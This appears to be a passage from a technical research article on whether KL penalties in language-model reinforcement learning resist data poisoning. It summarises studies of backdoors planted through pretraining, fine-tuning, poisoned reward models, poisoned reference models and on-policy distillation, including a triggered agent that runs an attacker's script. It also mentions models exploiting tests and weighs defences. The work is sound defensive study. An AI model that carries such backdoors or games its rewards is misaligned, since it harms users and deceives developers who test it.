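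Blagoev and colleagues had more success using token probabilities to filter the data. Each participant rejected any answer containing a token outside the 50 most likely under the current model. This stopped both the phrase and the library import, but not a planted arithmetic error, apparently because the wrong digit was among the 50 most likely tokens. Like the penalty, the filter is less effective against mistakes the model is already likely to make than against text it would rarely produce.

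Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, report that about 200 poisoned training examples can plant a backdoor even when the program that checks the answers is untouched. Their stated objective has no penalty toward a reference model, and their training details mention none, so the result can't show whether a penalty would have prevented the backdoor.

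## Why do recipes for reasoning models weaken or drop the penalty, and what is left in its place?

Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor in a model trained with no KL penalty, a setup that is now common. Many recipes for reasoning models have lowered β, updated the reference model during training, or removed the penalty, mostly for speed and stability. These changes also affect how much a poisoned reward can change the model's behavior, which the odds rule can roughly estimate.

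### From a β of 0.05 to none

In training on human preferences, the KL coefficient β stayed in a narrow range for years. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 or 0.03 for their summarization runs in 2019, and *REBEL* (2024) uses 0.05 for all five algorithms it compares on a summarization task.

When recipes began training on verifiable rewards, some weakened the penalty and others dropped it. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeekMath (the 2024 work that introduced GRPO) and DeepSeek-R1 among the recipes that keep a penalty but reset the reference to a recent copy of the policy. ProRL, a 2025 recipe, does the same. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DAPO dropped the penalty to improve performance. Others then copied the setting. For example, *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*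 (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets the penalty's coefficient β to zero "for simplicity in optimization" and cites DAPO and two other papers as precedent. A zero chosen for simplicity or by precedent is little evidence of whether a penalty would have hurt performance.

Several prominent recipes in 2026 have no KL penalty. The team behind the open-weight model GLM-5 based its reasoning training on IcePop, a method that includes a KL penalty, but removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training that Moonshot AI's Kimi recipes, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference model.

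In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks on a computer's command line, and their runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small KL penalty made the collapses less severe but lowered the reward overall, so they set β = 0 in the final recipe. They don't report the β they tried or any figures for the comparison, so it isn't clear how much the penalty lowered the reward.

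Some recipes still use the penalty. Open-instruct, the open-source training code that Ivison and colleagues extended, has a fixed β of 0.05, according to Lambert. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) keep a penalty toward a reference that they update from time to time, and beat DAPO by up to 6 percentage points on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

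### Why developers turned it down

The usual reason is that a reasoning model has to end up far from where it started. The earlier calculations gave at most 4.6 nats for a model to go from solving a task in one attempt out of a hundred to solving it every time, but only if the policy does nothing except drop its wrong answers. Real training also changes how the model writes. If the model learns to write 4,000 tokens of reasoning, each of which differs from the reference by 0.02 nats on average, the total is 80 nats. When the code subtracts the penalty from the reward, this lowers the reward by 4 points at β = 0.05, four times the reward for a correct answer, and by 0.08 points at β = 0.001.

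Small differences in reward cause a separate problem. Huang and colleagues point out that with a fixed reference, β has to shrink in proportion to the gap the developer will accept between the policy's reward and the best possible reward. If the best answer earns 0.05 more than a common mediocre one, then at β = 0.05 the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the best answer over the mediocre one by only 2.7. A developer who wants the model to strongly prefer the best answer needs a much lower β, and at that β a poisoned bonus of 0.05 would shift the odds just as much.

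Huang and colleagues also prove that a penalty toward a fixed reference can fail to preserve good behavior that the base model already has. In their example, the base model gives the best answer at least one time in six. Training uses exact gradients and a separate parameter for each answer, so neither sampling noise nor shared weights cause the failure. The average reward rises throughout, but the early gains come from other answers, and the probability of the best one becomes exponentially small. Training then stalls for a very long time, because an answer the policy almost never gives contributes almost nothing to the update. This happens at any penalty weight β, including zero. The penalty pulls back strongly only after the best answer has nearly vanished. They constructed the example for the proof but expect the effect to occur in real training too. They propose moving the reference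 during training.

Another reason is trust in the reward. Lambert argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models, so the penalty is less necessary. This is plausible for a math problem with one right answer but much less convincing for agents. After making the first version of their dataset, Ivison and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, inspect all 14,601 of their command-line tasks. It judged that in 76% the checking program was too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the task, and that in another 11% the agent could find the answer or the tests. It found no problem in only 8%. The team then used the same model to repair most of the tasks. Even if half of those verdicts were wrong, many of the original tasks could have rewarded agents that hadn't done the work.

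Wang and colleagues describe a milder version in mathematics. One existing method adds a reward for short answers to the reward for correct ones. When they trained Qwen2.5 7B this way with GRPO, the reward rose steadily while the answers got shorter, until the model mostly stopped reasoning and recited memorized answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test, was 63%, compared with 78% after training on correctness alone. They did not test whether a KL penalty would have prevented this.

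A reference model also uses memory and time, because the trainer has to load a second model and run every output through it. For a 9-billion-parameter model like the main one Ivison and colleagues trained, the second copy takes about 18 gigabytes at the usual precision. A developer who sees no benefit from the penalty can drop it to save memory and time.

The last reason, which Lambert considers decisive for agents, is that training now tends to break because the model being trained and the model that sampled the outputs assign them different probabilities. Developers usually sample outputs with one program and update the model with another, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. To save time, many also run the two in parallel, so the outputs come from a version of the model that is already several updates old. Long tasks make this worse. In Ivison and colleagues'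 experiments, instability increased once the agent took more than 10 turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than 5. A penalty toward the starting model addresses this mismatch only indirectly.

The penalty does help keep training stable, though. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without the penalty easily collapsed and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. Shah and colleagues trained with outputs from a sampling model up to ten updates behind, and their runs were stable at β = 0.005 but not without a penalty. But developers found other tools for stability that reduce reward less.

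### A penalty that stabilizes training can be far too weak to stop a poison

A KL penalty with β = 0.0001 works for its developers' purposes, but a bonus of less than a thousandth of a correct answer's reward can overcome it, as the earlier odds-rule example showed. Knowing that a model "was trained with a KL penalty" is therefore almost useless to a defender who doesn't also know the value of β.

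The penalty's effect also depends on how the code computes it. Liu and colleagues compare how strongly two versions push back when the policy's probability for an output has moved away from the reference's. The correct strength is β times the log-ratio of the two probabilities. GRPO's usual estimate is close to that only for small changes, and its downward push never exceeds β. The table leaves out the factor β.

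| Policy's probability compared with the reference's | Correct push | GRPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times as high | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as high | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Twice as high | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 |
| A tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| A hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

A positive number means that the penalty lowers the output's probability, and a negative number means that the penalty raises it. The top rows show why the penalty did so little to resist Blagoev and colleagues' planted phrase. The bottom rows show that GRPO's version of the penalty responds strongly when the policy has almost stopped producing an output that the reference model produces. But the policy then produces that output so rarely that the corrections are large and infrequent, which Liu and colleagues warn can make training unstable.

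Both problems have known fixes. The code can subtract the log-ratio from the reward, or add half the squared log-ratio to the loss, which Liu and colleagues prove gives the same gradient on average when the outputs come from the current policy. ProRL uses the squared version. The correct penalty also seems to produce better models, so a defender who asks for it isn't asking for worse performance. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on math at β = 0.05, and subtracting the log-ratio from the reward gave scores 6% higher on math tests and 19% higher on college science questions than GRPO's estimate did (relative, not percentage points). With Llama 3.1 8B, the gains were 16% and 4%.

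Reusing old outputs adds another error. Outputs from an earlier version of the policy each need a weight to correct for the difference from the current one. Liu and colleagues find that common code for GRPO-style penalties omits this weight, and Zhang and colleagues identify and correct the same mismatch. Shah and colleagues caution that with old outputs, none of the four standard arrangements they tested gives exactly the intended gradient, although two were stable in practice.

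### Moving the reference divides β by the number of rounds

With a moving reference, training runs in rounds. During each round the penalty pulls toward the current reference, and at the end a copy of the policy becomes the new reference. If every round continues until it reaches its best policy, the result is easy to work out. The first round multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), and the second round starts from that result and multiplies by the same factor again. After k rounds,

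$$\pi_k(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{k-1}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{k\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the original reference and ∝ leaves out the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the best policy for a fixed reference with the coefficient β/k. Three rounds at 0.05 end where a single round at 0.017 would.

Here is what happens to library B if it starts at 1%, the bonus is 0.1 and β = 0.05.

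| Rounds completed | B's share | KL from the current reference (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 36% | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 80% | 0.42 | 3.20 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.12 | 4.32 |

The third column gives the KL at the end of each round, just before the reset. It never exceeds 0.42 nats, even though the policy ends up more than 4 nats from where it began, so a training log that reports only this number doesn't reveal the total drift. With a fixed reference at this β, a one-in-a-million behavior would reach only 0.0007%, but with resets it reaches 55% after seven rounds, provided the policy samples it at all.

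In practice, rounds stop early, which slows the process. If each round covers only half the distance to its best policy, measured in log-odds, six rounds move the policy as far as three complete ones. But if resets are very frequent, the policy hardly leaves the current reference before the next reset, so the penalty stays close to zero and the run behaves much like one with β = 0.

In theory, resetting the reference does less to weaken the protection against drift in behavior the reward ignores. Two outputs with equal rewards gain the same factor in every round, so their probabilities keep the ratio they had under the original reference. In a real run, however, each reset also builds any accidental drift since the last one into the new reference. The next round's penalty then holds the policy near that drifted copy, including any poisoned behavior it has picked up.

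Huang and colleagues recommend resets because they allow a strong penalty, which makes each round easy to solve, while the sequence of rounds still reaches the best possible reward. They prove this for a simplified model with fixed pretrained features. This is an advantage when the reward is sound, but the same method will also reach the highest reward when the reward is poisoned. The β in a configuration file therefore means little without the number of resets.

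Huang and colleagues also qualify the statement that Kimi uses no reference. The Kimi algorithms they study train the policy so that, for each output, the log of the ratio of its probability to the previous policy's probability matches the output's reward minus a baseline. If the fit is exact, each round multiplies the odds between two outputs by an exponential of the difference in their rewards, as it would under a KL penalty toward the previous policy. They therefore treat these algorithms as having an implicit penalty whose reference keeps moving. This is compatible with Lambert's description, because no fixed model holds the policy near its start.

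### Clipping and masks look only at the sampling model

What most of the 2026 recipes have in place of the penalty is a rule that ignores or limits unreliable updates. *GLM-5* combines two such rules. A mask discards any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of 2 between the sampling program and the training program. Clipping then limits the policy's change on each token relative to the version that produced the batch, with a range of 0.8 to 1.28. (The report uses the letter β for the mask's limit and sets it to 2, which a hasty reader could mistake for an extremely strong KL penalty.)

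The mask in GLM-5's reasoning training compares two calculations for the same version of the model, so it doesn't measure how far training has moved the policy. The clipping does measure this, but only from the start of each batch, so B's share can still climb step by step, as in the earlier clipping example.

Ivison and colleagues use a different mask, called DPPO, which drops a token when its probabilities under the current policy and the sampling model differ by more than about 0.1. At most, this slows a poison down. B's share could rise by almost 10 percentage points each time the sampling model is updated to match the policy, so it could go from 1% to 90% in about ten such steps, and their runs last 500 steps.

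Another set of agent runs suggests that these masks rarely take effect. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching documents. The masked share of tokens stayed below 1% for most of the run and rose to 4.8% only at step 800. The KL from the sampling model ended between 0.0033 and 0.0038 nats for methods that had moved their policies by quite different amounts, so it is useless for spotting drift, though it can help spot a numerical problem.

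Clipping and masks were designed to stop sudden jumps, but a rewarded poison can take hold gradually, so neither restrains it for long. They are no better at restraining slow, unrewarded drift.

### Training on the policy's own outputs keeps it closer to its start, except where the reward pulls it away

Reinforcement learning has one source of restraint even without a KL penalty, because the policy trains on its own outputs. An update can make some of those outputs more common but doesn't show the policy anyone else's. Lambert summarizes the main evidence, *RL's Razor* (2026) by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal. Among the many policies that solve a new task, training on the policy's own outputs tends to find those with a low KL from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning that reaches the same performance moves the model further and makes it forget more. KL from the original model accounted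 for 96% of the variation in forgetting.

In another comparison from Lambert's lecture, researchers trained a model on a navigation task with directions such as "north" and tested it with directions such as "left". Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the changed task from 81% to 92%, while supervised training lowered it to 1%. Lambert also shows a run on OLMo 2 7B, an open model, with β = 0. Over about a million training attempts, the reward climbed while the KL from the starting model rose and then fluctuated without growing out of control, a pattern he calls healthy.

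This should help limit drift that no reward encourages. If programs using library A and library B earn the same reward, a policy that keeps the original mix is closer to the starting model than one that doesn't, and training on the policy's own outputs should favor keeping that mix. But this isn't guaranteed. By Sinha and colleagues' equation, ordinary gradient ascent can widen a gap between equally rewarded outcomes. In a model with shared weights, the choice of library can also change as a side effect of other changes.

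The tendency to stay close to the original model does not prevent poisoning that the grader rewards, because it only chooses among policies that earn a high reward. If a tampered grader fails every program that does not import B, the nearest policy that passes imports B every time, so staying close to the original model no longer means keeping A. A small bonus for B exerts a weaker pull, but it still favors B in every batch that contains both libraries, and at β = 0 nothing in the objective balances it. Consistent with this, UK AISI's models without a penalty learned to exploit the tests, and Guo and colleagues' backdoor took hold, even though both teams trained on the policy's own outputs.

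The R² of 0.96 describes how much models forget in general, so it doesn't show that a defender could detect a poison from the average KL. A backdoor on a few prompts gets lost in this average too. For example, the earlier switch to B on 2% of the training prompts adds only about 0.04 nats to the measure in *RL's Razor*, which averages over the original model's outputs.

The last step of GLM-5's recipe again pulls the model toward other models. *GLM-5* describes this step as on-policy cross-stage distillation, which keeps the model from losing abilities it gained in earlier stages. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes the outputs and the update reduces its KL from a teacher model, so the teacher serves as the reference. This might undo some of the drift from a later stage, but it would preserve any planted preference that the teachers already share.

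## Can the reference model itself be attacked?

The earlier calculations assumed a clean reference. But the reference is usually the SFT checkpoint, and an attacker who poisoned the pretraining text or the SFT examples has already changed it. The policy then starts with the planted habit, and the penalty compares it with a model that has the same habit.

### The penalty keeps whatever the reference does

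Suppose an attacker has poisoned the SFT data so that the reference imports library B in 90% of its programs on one type of task. If the grader doesn't check the library, the equal-reward result implies that B stays at 90% for any β above zero. This adds nothing to the KL, so the training log looks normal.

If the grader marks down programs with B, the penalty works against the correction. Cutting B's share from 90% to 1% lowers its odds from 9 to 1/99, a factor of 891. By the odds rule, this takes a reward gap of β × ln 891, or about 6.8β. The table also gives B's final share when programs with B earn 0.3 points less than the others.

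| β | Reward gap needed to cut B from 90% to 1% | B's final share with a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 31% |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0003% |

At β = 0.3, even a grader that fails every program with B can't reduce B's share to 1%, because a pass is worth only one point. The gap in the middle column equals the bonus an attacker would need to raise B from 1% to 90% under a clean reference. Raising β to resist a poisoned reward therefore makes a poisoned reference harder to correct, and the right β depends on whether the developer trusts the reward or the reference more.

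*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the reward gap needed to overcome a reference model's preference for the worse of two answers. If the gap is smaller than β times the log of the reference's odds in favor of the worse answer, the best policy still prefers that answer. For a nine-to-one preference, the log odds are 2.2 nats, so at β = 0.3 a gap of 0.66 only makes the two answers equally likely. The paper points out that a policy that still prefers the worse answer is then the best trade between reward and KL, so training has not malfunctioned.

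All of this applies to prompts used in training. If none of them contains a backdoor's trigger, whether the backdoor survives depends on how training on them affects the model's behavior on triggered prompts, and two 2026 studies report very different results.

### A backdoor from pretraining survived three clean stages

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then turned each model into a command-line agent using only clean data. The backdoor makes the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server when the user's request mentions a file path containing a certain company's name.

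The team post-trained the model in three stages, starting with SFT. The second stage was DPO on safety preferences, with β = 0.2 and the frozen SFT model as the reference. The third was GRPO on 200 command-line tasks, with a KL coefficient of 0.02. After each stage, the team gave the agent about 1,000 triggered requests, 32 times each. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter model, averaged over three seeds.

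| Stage | Requests where at least one of 32 tries ran the script | Share of single tries that ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 30.2% | 3.8% |
| SFT | 92.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO | 91.3% | 48.3% |
| GRPO | 92.7% | 50.9% |

On a separate set of ordinary requests, the agents never ran the script after any post-training stage, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of skill. The backdoor was weaker in smaller models. After GRPO, it was at 51.9% in the model with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% in the one with 0.6 billion. It was also much weaker when the trigger was a rare string of characters inserted into the request, at 10.5% for the largest model. A single run with the rare string and a poison rate of 0.0005% (2,500 documents) still gave 1.4%.

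Two of the three stages used a reference model, and both left the backdoor almost unchanged. That fits the theory, but it is weak evidence that the penalty preserved the backdoor, because Hu and colleagues did not vary β or run the pipeline without a penalty. The clean data also contained few or no triggered requests, so the backdoor might have survived equally well with β = 0.

### A backdoor from fine-tuning vanished under clean preference training

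In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during SFT. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models on 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the models to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 90 of the refusal examples (2%) made the models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase.

They then trained the models on clean harmlessness preferences, with the poisoned SFT model as the reference. Both DPO at β = 0.1 and PPO at β = 0.3 cut the attack's success to near zero for every model.

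The odds rule suggests why the poisoned reference didn't prevent this. A learned reward model can easily produce the gap of 2.0 needed at β = 0.3. In one of the Llama tests, a clean reward model gave a poisoned model's answers an average score of −5.2 on triggered requests and 1.1 on the same kind of request without the trigger, a gap of 6.3. With DPO at β = 0.1, the loss keeps changing the odds until they have moved by about 30 nats, while a behavior that occurs 90% of the time is only 2.2 nats above even odds.

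The backdoor came back when the attacker also poisoned the preferences. On Qwen3 1.7B, poisoning up to 4% of the refusals had no effect after clean DPO. Poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the refusals gave a success rate of 92.8%. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 examples) and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues call the two poisons additive, as the DPO formula predicts. The loss determines how far the odds move from the reference's odds, so the final log-odds are the sum of the contributions from the poisoned reference and the poisoned pairs.

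With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's comparisons did almost nothing by itself. Combining it with the poisoned SFT model revived the backdoor in the larger models, though Qwen3 1.7B resisted even at 10% poisoning. A poisoned reference, which Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs also had, makes the attack much easier. A poisoned reward model has to add a bonus of 2.7 to raise a behavior from 0.1% to 90% at β = 0.3. If the reference already shows the behavior 90% of the time, the reward model only has to stop penalizing it.

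In a three-stage pipeline, clean DPO between SFT and PPO largely suppressed the SFT backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could no longer revive it. PPO used the DPO model as its reference, so this suppression applied to the reference as well as the policy.

The simplest explanation for the two studies' different results is that clean training graded the planted behavior in only one of them. Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, and their clean preference pairs marked such compliance as worse. The pairs didn't contain the trigger, but what the models learned from them carried over to triggered requests. Hu and colleagues also used harmlessness pairs, but their backdoor ran a script in response to an innocent setup request, a behavior those pairs don't cover.

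Two other differences could matter. Hu and colleagues' DPO stage was gentle, with about 220 updates at a fifth of Sanderson and colleagues' learning rate. Poison that a model has absorbed over 100 billion tokens may be harder to remove than poison from 90 fine-tuning examples. Neither team ran the test that would settle whether the grader matters, which is to plant one backdoor and try to train it away with and without a grader that checks for it. A planted preference for library B is closer to Hu and colleagues' case, because no grader checks the library.

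### A reference the attacker supplies separately

The reference can be a different model from the one that training started from. A developer might download it, get it from another team, or load it from a file that somebody has replaced. If the reference is poisoned, the penalty will pull even a clean policy toward the poisoned behavior.

Suppose the policy imports B 1% of the time and the replaced reference imports it 90% of the time. Staying at 1% gives a KL of 2.2 nats, which lowers the objective by 0.22 at β = 0.1 and by 0.04 at β = 0.02. If the reward doesn't depend on the library, the best policy imports B 90% of the time, as the reference does. Keeping B at 1% would require the reward for importing it to be 6.8β lower than the reward for not importing it.

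Without the reward, only the KL term remains, and training becomes on-policy distillation (the last step of GLM-5's recipe) with the reference as the teacher. Experiments with poisoned teachers therefore come close to testing a poisoned reference, except that they have no reward competing with the KL term.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, planted backdoors in teachers with 3 to 32 billion parameters and distilled those teachers into clean students. They supplied only prompts, with no poisoned answers. With the trigger in 0.5% of prompts, the attack success rate in the students was 31.7% to 71.7%, depending on the teacher and student. With the trigger in 2%, it reached 89.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. Three methods that train on fixed answers from the teacher gave rates of 53% to 62% for the same pair.

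The backdoor also passed to the students when the team discarded every harmful answer the students wrote. A policy can usually learn a behavior from a reward only if it samples that behavior, but this form of the KL compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, including those the student didn't sample.

In *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026) used teachers that were safer than the students on ordinary prompts but harmful on triggered ones. With 1,000 clean prompts and 30 triggered ones, the attack succeeded about 67% of the time on a student with 3 billion parameters and 50% on one with 7 billion. Without the trigger, both students complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, less often than before distillation, so a developer who ran only ordinary safety tests would conclude that the training had worked.

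The penalty in reinforcement learning is usually computed only on the token the policy sampled, and Luo and colleagues found that this version transfers the backdoor more slowly. With just 10 triggered prompts, the 3-billion-parameter student's backdoor rate was above 40% after 12 epochs when the KL covered the student's 4 or 16 most likely tokens, and still near zero when it covered only the sampled one. Limiting the size of each token's log-ratio delayed the transfer further in some settings but did not reliably prevent it. Slow transfer doesn't make the student safe, because the rate can stay near zero and then rise quickly. Even when the KL covered several tokens, the same student's rate was near zero at epoch 8 and 67% by epoch 16.

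These studies use the KL at full strength. None of them measures how quickly a poisoned reference would affect a model trained on a reward with a KL coefficient of 0.02, and the effect would probably be much slower. They also put the trigger in the training prompts, so an attacker would need some influence over the task set as well as the reference.

Such tests should include a control run on the same data with β = 0, to check whether the model learns the backdoor without the KL penalty. In a different kind of distillation experiment, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (*Inherited or Learned?*, 2026) found that Llama and Gemma students learned a backdoor from 150 poisoned examples without any teacher if the trigger came at the end of the instruction. Only a small Qwen student needed the teacher.

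### A clean reference can allow what its authors would never do

A reference model can also fail without being poisoned. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a penalty toward a model that predicts how trusted people behave is much weaker than a penalty toward those people's actual behavior.

Part of the problem is that a policy and a trusted programmer can both be close in KL to the reference model while the policy is far from the programmer. Suppose the programmer never imports a hostile library, and a reference model trained to imitate the programmer gives that import a probability of 1% because its training data doesn't rule it out. The programmer's KL from the model is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the model exactly has zero KL from the model but infinite KL from the programmer.

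Their main theorem is about situations that have never come up before. It treats the reference as an ideal Bayesian predictor, which gives more weight to hypotheses about the trusted people's behavior that a shorter program can express. The argument has four steps.

1. For every hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one that makes identical predictions until some new event happens, and after that pursues the reward as effectively as possible.
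2. Because the event has never happened, both hypotheses fit all the data equally well, and the predictor can't discard the strange one.
3. If the strange hypothesis takes Δ more bits to write down, the predictor still gives it at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the normal one.
4. A policy that waits for the event and then follows the strange hypothesis therefore stays within about 0.7Δ nats of the predictor.

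Twenty extra bits equal 14 nats, about the same KL divergence as making a one-in-a-million behavior happen every time. The policy incurs this penalty once, however long it goes on collecting the reward. At β = 0.05, the whole penalty is 0.7 points. More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

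They tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. A policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral played the student and was also the reference model. They built the policy so that its total KL over a 256-token conversation could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats, rather than subtracting a penalty.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and reliably earned half a point. The first few silences used most of the budget. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, because it continues whatever pattern a text already shows, so staying silent added almost no KL. With 10 nats, the policy did this less consistently. Longer conversations with the same budget contained at least as large a share of empty replies.

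GPT-3.5 Turbo judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of comparisons and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%. A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages 0.08 nats per token, which would look small in a log. The policy adopted a new strategy within a hard limit on KL, which is relevant to the LessWrong dispute over whether the penalty restrains strategies.

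The theorem concerns an idealized predictor that no computer can run, and it proves that a bad policy exists within a small KL, not that training will find it. Silence is a simple strategy, but not because it earns the most reward, so Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't support the claim that the best-rewarded strategies tend to be simple. The experiment also had only three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the policy had learned too little. Still, the result shows that a model which continues patterns makes a poor anchor once the policy has started a bad pattern.

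They propose a more pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it, rather than the average. If the programmer would never import the hostile library under one plausible hypothesis, the reference gives that import zero probability, and no policy with a finite KL from the reference can choose it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the system uses the remainder as the probability of asking a person for help. As long as the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, a limit on KL from this reference is at least as strict as the same limit on KL from the people.

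The drawback is that the system sometimes has to stop and wait for human help, though the theory shows that it asks less often over time. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on that where mistakes could be catastrophic.

### Choosing a reference the attacker has not reached

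If the poison arrived during SFT, a developer could use the model from before SFT as the reference. On training prompts where the poison shows, the penalty would then pull the policy away from it without help from the grader. But the older model doesn't write like an assistant, so the penalty would also work against everything useful the policy learned in SFT. As with long reasoning, the developer would have to lower β, which would weaken the protection.

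An older checkpoint doesn't help if the poison came before it. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the base model was already poisoned but ran the script in only 3.8% of tries because it had not yet learned the chat format. Across seeds, the share of requests with at least one success in 32 tries ranged from 1.3% to 85%. A poisoned base model may therefore pass a backdoor test because it can't show the backdoor yet. A moving reference also takes in later poison when it is reset.

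Two references from different sources are another option. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties toward several models is equivalent to a single penalty toward their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Earlier work by Le and colleagues leads to a harmonic mean instead, which stays closer to the lower of the two probabilities. Suppose a poisoned reference uses library B 90% of the time, a clean one has equal weight, and the two otherwise write the same programs. The combined reference then uses B this often:

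| B's share under the clean reference | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 72% |
| 1% | 23% | 10% |
| One in a million | 0.3% | 0.001% |

A second reference is very effective against behavior the clean model almost never shows, but nearly useless against bad behavior the clean model partly shares. It also requires memory for another model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) notes that experiments with the geometric mean have used only two references, so how well it works with more is unknown.

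Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, apply a similar idea when a system answers users, rather than during training. Their algorithm draws an answer from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if even the lowest probabilities the models assign to it are reasonably high. If it accepts nothing after a set number of rounds, it declines to answer.

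Suppose one model uses B 90% of the time, the other two use it 1% of the time, and the developer assumes that at least two of the three are safe. B then appears in 1.8% of the accepted programs, and with five rounds the algorithm declines 1.7% of the time. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in two of the three models to get it through reliably.

Real models are much harder to combine, because even harmless ones often give each other's answers very low probabilities, so the algorithm would decline to answer most of the time. Kalai and colleagues tested it on synthetic distributions and image generation, not on long programs. The models also need to be independent, since three models pretrained on the same poisoned web text give no more protection than one.

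Checking where the reference came from takes less work. If the reference is supposed to be a copy of the starting policy, the developer can compare cryptographic hashes of the two files. The hashes will differ if anyone has altered even one weight. Checking that the KL is zero at the first training step is weaker, because a replaced reference with a backdoor could match the policy on every prompt without the trigger. Neither check detects poisoning that is present in both models.

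A defense that Fu and colleagues tested on a teacher and student model might also work for a reference model from outside. They ran the teacher on each prompt and on a version with its uncommon words replaced by synonyms. When the two sets of probabilities differed too much, the student learned from the reworded version. This cut attack success from 89% to 15%. The defense relies on the trigger being a rare word, so it might miss an ordinary-looking file path like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A developer would also have to run the reference model twice on each prompt.

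Hu and colleagues recommend controlling the sources of pretraining data, but they doubt that filters can catch every poisoned document, because theirs read like ordinary technical writing and made up only a thousandth of the text. They consider it more practical to check what the finished agent does by running it in a sandbox with few privileges and asking a person to confirm risky commands. For library B, the equivalent is a list of approved packages that the build system enforces regardless of what the model writes.

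## Can the penalty be made a better brake?

Even with a clean reference, the KL penalty does little against behavior the reference already shows fairly often. It also does little against a backdoor, because averaging over thousands of ordinary prompts hides the few where the policy has changed. Raising β helps, but it also slows honest learning. Researchers have proposed replacing the KL with other measures of distance, or applying it to different prompts and tokens. Each proposal can be judged by how hard it makes raising the use of library B from 30%, from 1%, or from one in a million, whether it still works when B is rewarded only on prompts with a trigger, and how much honest learning it prevents. All the proposals compare the policy with a reference, so none of them removes a habit that an attacker has already planted in the reference.

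### Capping how much likelier an output can become

Suppose no output is allowed to become more than ten times as likely as it was under the reference. The share of programs with B is the sum of their probabilities, so it can't grow more than tenfold either. If B appears in 1% of programs under the reference, it can't exceed 10%, and if it appears in one in a million, it can't exceed one in 100,000, whatever the reward. If it starts at 30%, it can still reach 100%.

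The cap is much stricter than a limit on KL. A policy that respects the cap stays within ln 10 = 2.3 nats of the reference, but a policy limited only to 2.3 nats can raise the probability of B from 1% to 64%, or from one in a million to 20%.

The cap comes from Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions of a trusted base distribution by expected reward and picks at random from the top 10%. Those actions become ten times as likely, and the rest are never chosen. Taylor shows that the expected harm from using a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from using the base distribution.

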